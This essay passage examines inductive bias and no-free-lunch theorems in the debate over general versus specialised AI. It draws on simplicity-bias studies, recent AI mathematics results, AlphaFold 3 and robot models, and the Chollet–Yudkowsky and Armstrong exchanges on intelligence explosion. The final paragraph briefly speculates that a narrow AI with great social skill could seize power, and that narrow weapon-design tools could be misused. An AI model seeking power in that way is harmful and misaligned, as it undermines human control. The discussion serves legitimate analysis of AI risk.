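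His lesson does weaken a different claim, that engineers must give a system a separate bias for each subject. If a general method can learn what it needs about proteins from data, it can learn about another subject from other data. Sutton admits that some built-in assumptions remain. For example, the image networks of 2019 still used convolution, which applies the same small filter to every part of a picture.

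### A bias that many subjects share

One learner could do well at many subjects if its bias suited something they had in common. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, proposed that the common feature is simplicity, measured by the length of the shortest program that produces the data. They first checked that real data is simpler than random data. An ordinary compression program reduced a collection of Amazon reviews to 393 megabytes, but a shuffled version only to 837 megabytes. For a collection of recorded speech, the figures were 8.4 and 9.7 gigabytes.

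They then trained convolutional networks, which engineers had designed for images, on tables of data about subjects such as airline delays, turning each column into a pixel. Neighbouring columns in a table have no special connection, so the assumptions about images built into the networks didn't help. The networks still made good predictions for new cases. A mathematical guarantee based on how much the trained network can be compressed accounted for most of their success.

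The researchers also tested whether language models assign higher probabilities to simpler number sequences. They generated sequences from short formulas, such as (2 + i) × i, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15. The probability that GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially with the length of the shortest formula for it, and larger versions of the model had a stronger bias toward simple sequences.

GPT-3 might have learned this preference from its training text, so they also examined GPT-2 networks before any training. They had each network write strings of 100 binary symbols, and scored each string by the length of the shortest block that produces it when repeated. Random strings averaged 98.36, untrained networks averaged about 98.00, and the largest trained network in the test averaged 46.34. With 100,000 strings from each source, the difference between untrained networks and random strings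 is statistically clear but tiny. Nearly all of the preference in this test came from training. The score recognises only repetition, so a string with steadily lengthening runs of zeros would count as complex, although a short program can print it.

Another of their experiments bears directly on whether one system can replace two. The researchers blended the outputs of a small image classifier, GoogLeNet, and a larger one, ViT, with a penalty for relying on ViT. GoogLeNet did well on two small collections of pictures, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, while ViT did better on ImageNet, which has over a million pictures.

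| Classifier | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 93.8% | 75.2% | 69.8% |
| ViT | 72.0% | 48.1% | 81.1% |
| Both combined | 93.9% | 72.0% | 81.1% |

The combination matched the better network on two collections and fell about three percentage points short of it on the third. It takes more computation to run because it contains both networks, and the researchers fitted the balance between them separately for each collection. All three tests involved labelling pictures, so they had far more in common than tasks involving proteins and laundry do.

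### Preferences that data can override

In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) explains how a learner can have a strong bias and still be flexible. Wilson distinguishes restrictions, which rule out some solutions, from soft inductive biases, which only make some solutions less preferred.

His running example is fitting a curve to points. The curve may include powers of x up to x¹⁵, which lets it bend in very complicated ways. The method looks for the coefficients w₀, w₁, … that minimise:

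error on the data + Σ γʲ wⱼ²

Here wⱼ is the coefficient of xʲ, and γ is a number greater than 1, so higher powers are penalised more. If γ is 2, a coefficient of 1 on x adds 2 to the total, while the same coefficient on x¹⁵ adds 32,768. The method draws a straight line when the points lie on one, and when they follow a complicated curve, enough data outweighs the penalty. In Wilson's tests, this method did at least as well as both a simple curve and an unpenalised complicated one for every amount of data he tried.

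The same approach works for assumptions about a subject. Rotating a molecule doesn't change its chemistry, and engineers can either build that fact into a network as a fixed rule or make the network favor solutions consistent with it. Wilson cites experiments in which the preference often worked as well as the fixed rule when the symmetry was exact, and much better when it was only approximate. A system can therefore start with a bias suited to its subject and depart from it where it doesn't fit.

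Engineers once used different networks for images, text and tables, but now use transformers, the design behind large language models, for almost everything. Wilson thinks a shared preference for simplicity helps explain this change. He notes that researchers had often cited the no-free-lunch theorems as a reason to use a different network for each kind of data. In one comparison he describes, a language model trained only to continue text made numerical forecasts competitive with those of models built for forecasting.

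But a preference for simplicity does not suit every task equally. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested this preference on more than 20 datasets by varying the activation function, a small calculation that each unit in a network applies to its input. The usual choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero, and earlier research had linked it to networks' preference for simple solutions. Teney and colleagues repeatedly trained new networks and adjusted the function to improve their predictions on data held back from training.

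The best functions found for classifying images were hardly better than the standard ones. But new functions clearly helped when a network had to estimate a digit's value as a number instead of choosing among ten labels. On 16 tables of real data, ordinary networks generally did worse than decision trees, which sort cases through a series of simple questions. Networks with learned functions closed the gap by finding more complex solutions.

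This supports tailoring systems to their tasks, though the researchers needed to change only one component. They also measured complexity differently from Goldblum and colleagues, by how much a network's output rises and falls as one input gradually changes into another. A rule that depends on whether a number is odd or even is very complex by this measure, even though a one-line program can apply it. Their results are therefore stronger evidence against preferring smooth rules than against preferring short programs.

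### Mathematics

Results in mathematics have recently favoured general models. In 2024, two specialised systems from Google DeepMind, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, reached silver-medal standard on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. But people first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the systems took up to three days on some of them. A year later, general language models from OpenAI and Google achieved gold-medal scores on the new problems, working in ordinary language and within the contest's time limit. Google had given its model some special preparation, including a collection of good solutions and general hints. The later models also benefited from another year of progress, so their breadth may not explain the improvement.

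In May 2026 a general model from OpenAI solved a research problem that Paul Erdős had posed 80 years earlier. He asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The best arrangement known before then, based on a square grid, gives about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant. Its exponent approaches 1 as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that the same must be true of every arrangement. The model disproved this by finding arrangements, for infinitely many values of n, with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs for some fixed δ above zero. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, then showed that δ can be 0.014.

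OpenAI (2026) describes the system as a general-purpose reasoning model. The company had not trained it specifically for mathematics, given it extra machinery for searching proofs, or aimed it at this problem. Its training may still have included a great deal of mathematics along with other subjects. Breadth seems to have helped, because the proof answers a question in geometry with tools from algebraic number theory, a distant branch of mathematics. A system trained mainly on geometry might never have learned those tools. Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem* (2026) quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt, who called the proof the first result an AI had produced autonomously that he found exciting in itself.

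The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 involved more human guidance. The hypothesis sets a tight limit on how far the number of primes below a given value can stray from a standard estimate. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with Claude, the company's general-purpose AI. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that he started with a simpler mathematical setting, then steered Claude towards one where two ideas might combine. He says Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the proof runs to more than 250,000 pages. It was written as about 17 million lines of Lean, the proof-checking language, and the organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library endorsed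 it the next day.

In this case a general model worked with an expert and a specialised tool. Such combinations make the choice between generalists and specialists less important. A general AI doesn't have to play chess well if it can run a chess program, just as an accountant doesn't have to multiply as fast as a calculator. It only has to run the program when it's needed and use the result correctly.

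### Proteins and household robots

Protein structure prediction better supports Goldfeder and colleagues' argument, because the breakthrough came from AlphaFold, a system built for that task. But AlphaFold's later history shows that narrower is not always better. In 2024 its developers released AlphaFold 3, which also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. They removed some of the assumptions about geometry that they had built into the previous version, and reported that the new system was more accurate than specialised tools for several of these combinations. AlphaFold 3 is more general than those tools, though still specialised compared with a language model.

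Robots that do housework have also benefited from broader training. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence presented π0.5, a model that can control a robot tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. More than 97% of the examples in the first stage of training came from sources other than mobile robots doing housework, such as other kinds of robot and material from the web. When the researchers left out the data from other robots, the model did worse at the chores. The second stage of training concentrated on housework, so the model combined broad training with some specialisation.

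The improvement from other robots' data is the opposite of negative transfer. But it doesn't show that learning about proteins would help a robot fold laundry, because two robots with arms have much more in common than proteins and laundry do. A direct test would be to give two developers the same amount of computing power, have one train a model on a single subject and the other train a model on many, and compare the two models on new problems in that single subject. The published successes of general models don't show whether training on many subjects helps, because those models often used far more computing power than their specialised rivals.

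### Chollet's argument against an intelligence explosion

The need for bias is also part of an argument that people have little to fear from powerful AI. In his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, Chollet discussed a scenario in which an AI slightly better than humans at solving problems designs a better AI, which designs a better one still, until machines far surpass people. He argued that this scenario rests on a misunderstanding of intelligence.

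Part of his case rests on the no-free-lunch theorem, which holds that no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems. He reasoned that general intelligence therefore does not exist, and that intelligence makes sense only in relation to a specific problem. In his view, human intelligence is specialised in being human, just as an octopus's is specialised in being an octopus. He doubted that a newborn human brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days, because the brain comes with expectations about hands, a mouth and eyes.

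Other parts of Chollet's case don't depend on the theorem. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* reproduces Chollet's summary, in which he argues that the bottleneck for human intelligence is currently the environment, not the brain, and that most of that intelligence lies in civilisation. Chollet cited children who grew up without human company and never developed ordinary human abilities. Mind Matters (2018) quotes his claim that no single person can design an intelligence in one lifetime, since otherwise one of the billions who have lived would have done so. That may be true of people who work alone, but AI researchers work in teams and build on others' findings. An AI could also read the published research, and its owner could run many copies at once.

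### Yudkowsky's reply

In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky agreed that human minds would fail in a universe where the future had no describable relation to the past. But nobody lives in such a universe, so an AI doesn't need to succeed there. People can work on the Moon even though evolution never prepared them for it, since what they have learned from past experience still holds there. An octopus can't, so human intelligence solves a much broader problem than octopus intelligence does.

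He illustrated degrees of generality with a coin that may be biased. One forecaster always gives heads a probability of 73%. Another uses Laplace's rule of succession, which gives heads a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails. This probability starts at 1/2 and rises to 5/6 if the first four flips are heads.

One can calculate how much the second forecaster loses by being flexible. A standard score adds −log₂ p bits to a forecaster's total for each toss, where p is the probability it gave to the actual result, and a lower total is better. A forecast of 50% scores one bit whatever the result. The table shows the expected totals for 1,000 tosses of three coins.

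| Forecaster | Heads 50% of the time | Heads 73% of the time | Heads 7% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Always 73% | 1,172 | 841 | 1,789 |
| Laplace's rule | 1,004 | 846 | 371 |

Each fixed forecast is the best possible for one coin, but Laplace's rule comes within about five bits of it on that coin and does far better when the coin is different. Laplace's rule is therefore clearly more general than the other two forecasters in the table, although none of the three is best for every coin. Yudkowsky ranked humans as more general still, because they would notice that a sequence repeats heads, tails, tails, while Laplace's rule would only estimate that a third of the tosses are heads. He ranked Solomonoff's method, which no computer can run, above humans.

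He also disputed Chollet's claim about civilisation. Human Go players learn from centuries of recorded games and from stronger opponents. AlphaGo began with such records, but its successor AlphaGo Zero started without them, played against itself for three days and became far better than any human. Go makes this unusually easy because a computer can generate as many games as it needs and always determine who won. Mathematics has a similar advantage when a program like Lean can check the answers. Self-play can't reveal a drug's side effects, so Chollet's point about the environment is stronger in medicine than in Go.

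However, the part of his argument that relies on the theorem fails, because the theorem applies equally to people and chimpanzees, and people can still do far more. Someone who accepts strict limits on generality can still expect AGI. In *Generative AI vs. AGI*, a review of large language models, Goertzel (2023) repeated that every real system has such limits, but thought it quite unlikely that humans have reached the maximum, even for the tasks that evolution prepared them for.

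### Whether generality carries a heavy price

General AI could be possible and still be a poor choice for any task. Armstrong (2014), in *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, dismissed the no-free-lunch theorems as uninteresting because nobody needs an AI that performs well in every environment. But he wondered whether some broader obstacle might make general systems perform far worse than specialized ones. AI's successes up to then had come from narrow programs.

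He gave a model with three kinds of ability, social, spatial and scientific, each on a scale from 0 to 100. A system's power is the three scores multiplied together, so a very low score in one area does serious damage. He then imagined that three designs take equal effort to build:

| Design | Social | Spatial | Scientific | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Partly specialised | 20 | 20 | 5 | 2,000 |
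| Highly specialised | 100 | 5 | 5 | 2,500 |

The most specialised design has the highest power, even though multiplying the scores favours balanced designs. One could try combining a social specialist with a spatial one. If they worked together perfectly, their scores would be 100, 100 and 5, giving a power of 50,000. Armstrong instead imagined that they interfere with each other and end up with scores of 21, 21 and 5. Their power would then be 2,205, which is less than one specialist has alone.

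Armstrong deliberately invented these numbers, and he remained convinced that general intelligence is possible. In a comment on the essay, Wei Dai objected that people learned to be chemical engineers and programmers long before evolution produced any animal specialised for such work, which would be strange if general intelligence were a bad way to acquire special skills. Armstrong replied that evolution may be a poor guide to AI, and that humans score low on measures of intelligence that aren't designed around them.

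If a learner gives equal initial probability to a million possible rules, its total prediction error, measured in bits, is at most about 20 bits higher than if it had started with the right rule, because log₂ 1,000,000 is about 20. Generality therefore requires little extra data, but it can require much more computation, since a simple version of this learner has to check a million rules at every step. If Armstrong's obstacle exists, it is more likely to come from the computation required, or from interference between skills, than from a shortage of data.

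Evidence since 2014 makes severe interference look less likely. Armstrong argued that decades of disappointment should lower people's confidence in general AI, and by the same reasoning its recent successes should raise it. One general model can now write software, hold a conversation and prove theorems, and some of its mathematics goes beyond anything specialised systems achieved. Combining GoogLeNet with ViT barely reduced performance on two of the three collections, and training on data from other robots improved π0.5. The remaining weaknesses are uneven. In *Humanity's First Exam*, for example, most errors involved vision. These results don't refute what Armstrong said about effort, because companies spend enormous sums on general models, and a specialised system with the same budget might do better in its own field.

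Even if he was right about effort, AI wouldn't necessarily be safe. He concluded that the most dangerous AI might have minimal general ability and an overwhelming advantage in one area. A commenter pointed out that a system with great social skill and little else might be very good at taking power but unable to work out what to do with it. Another warned that a narrow tool for designing weapons or viruses would eventually reach people who would misuse it, and they could supply whatever general intelligence it lacked.
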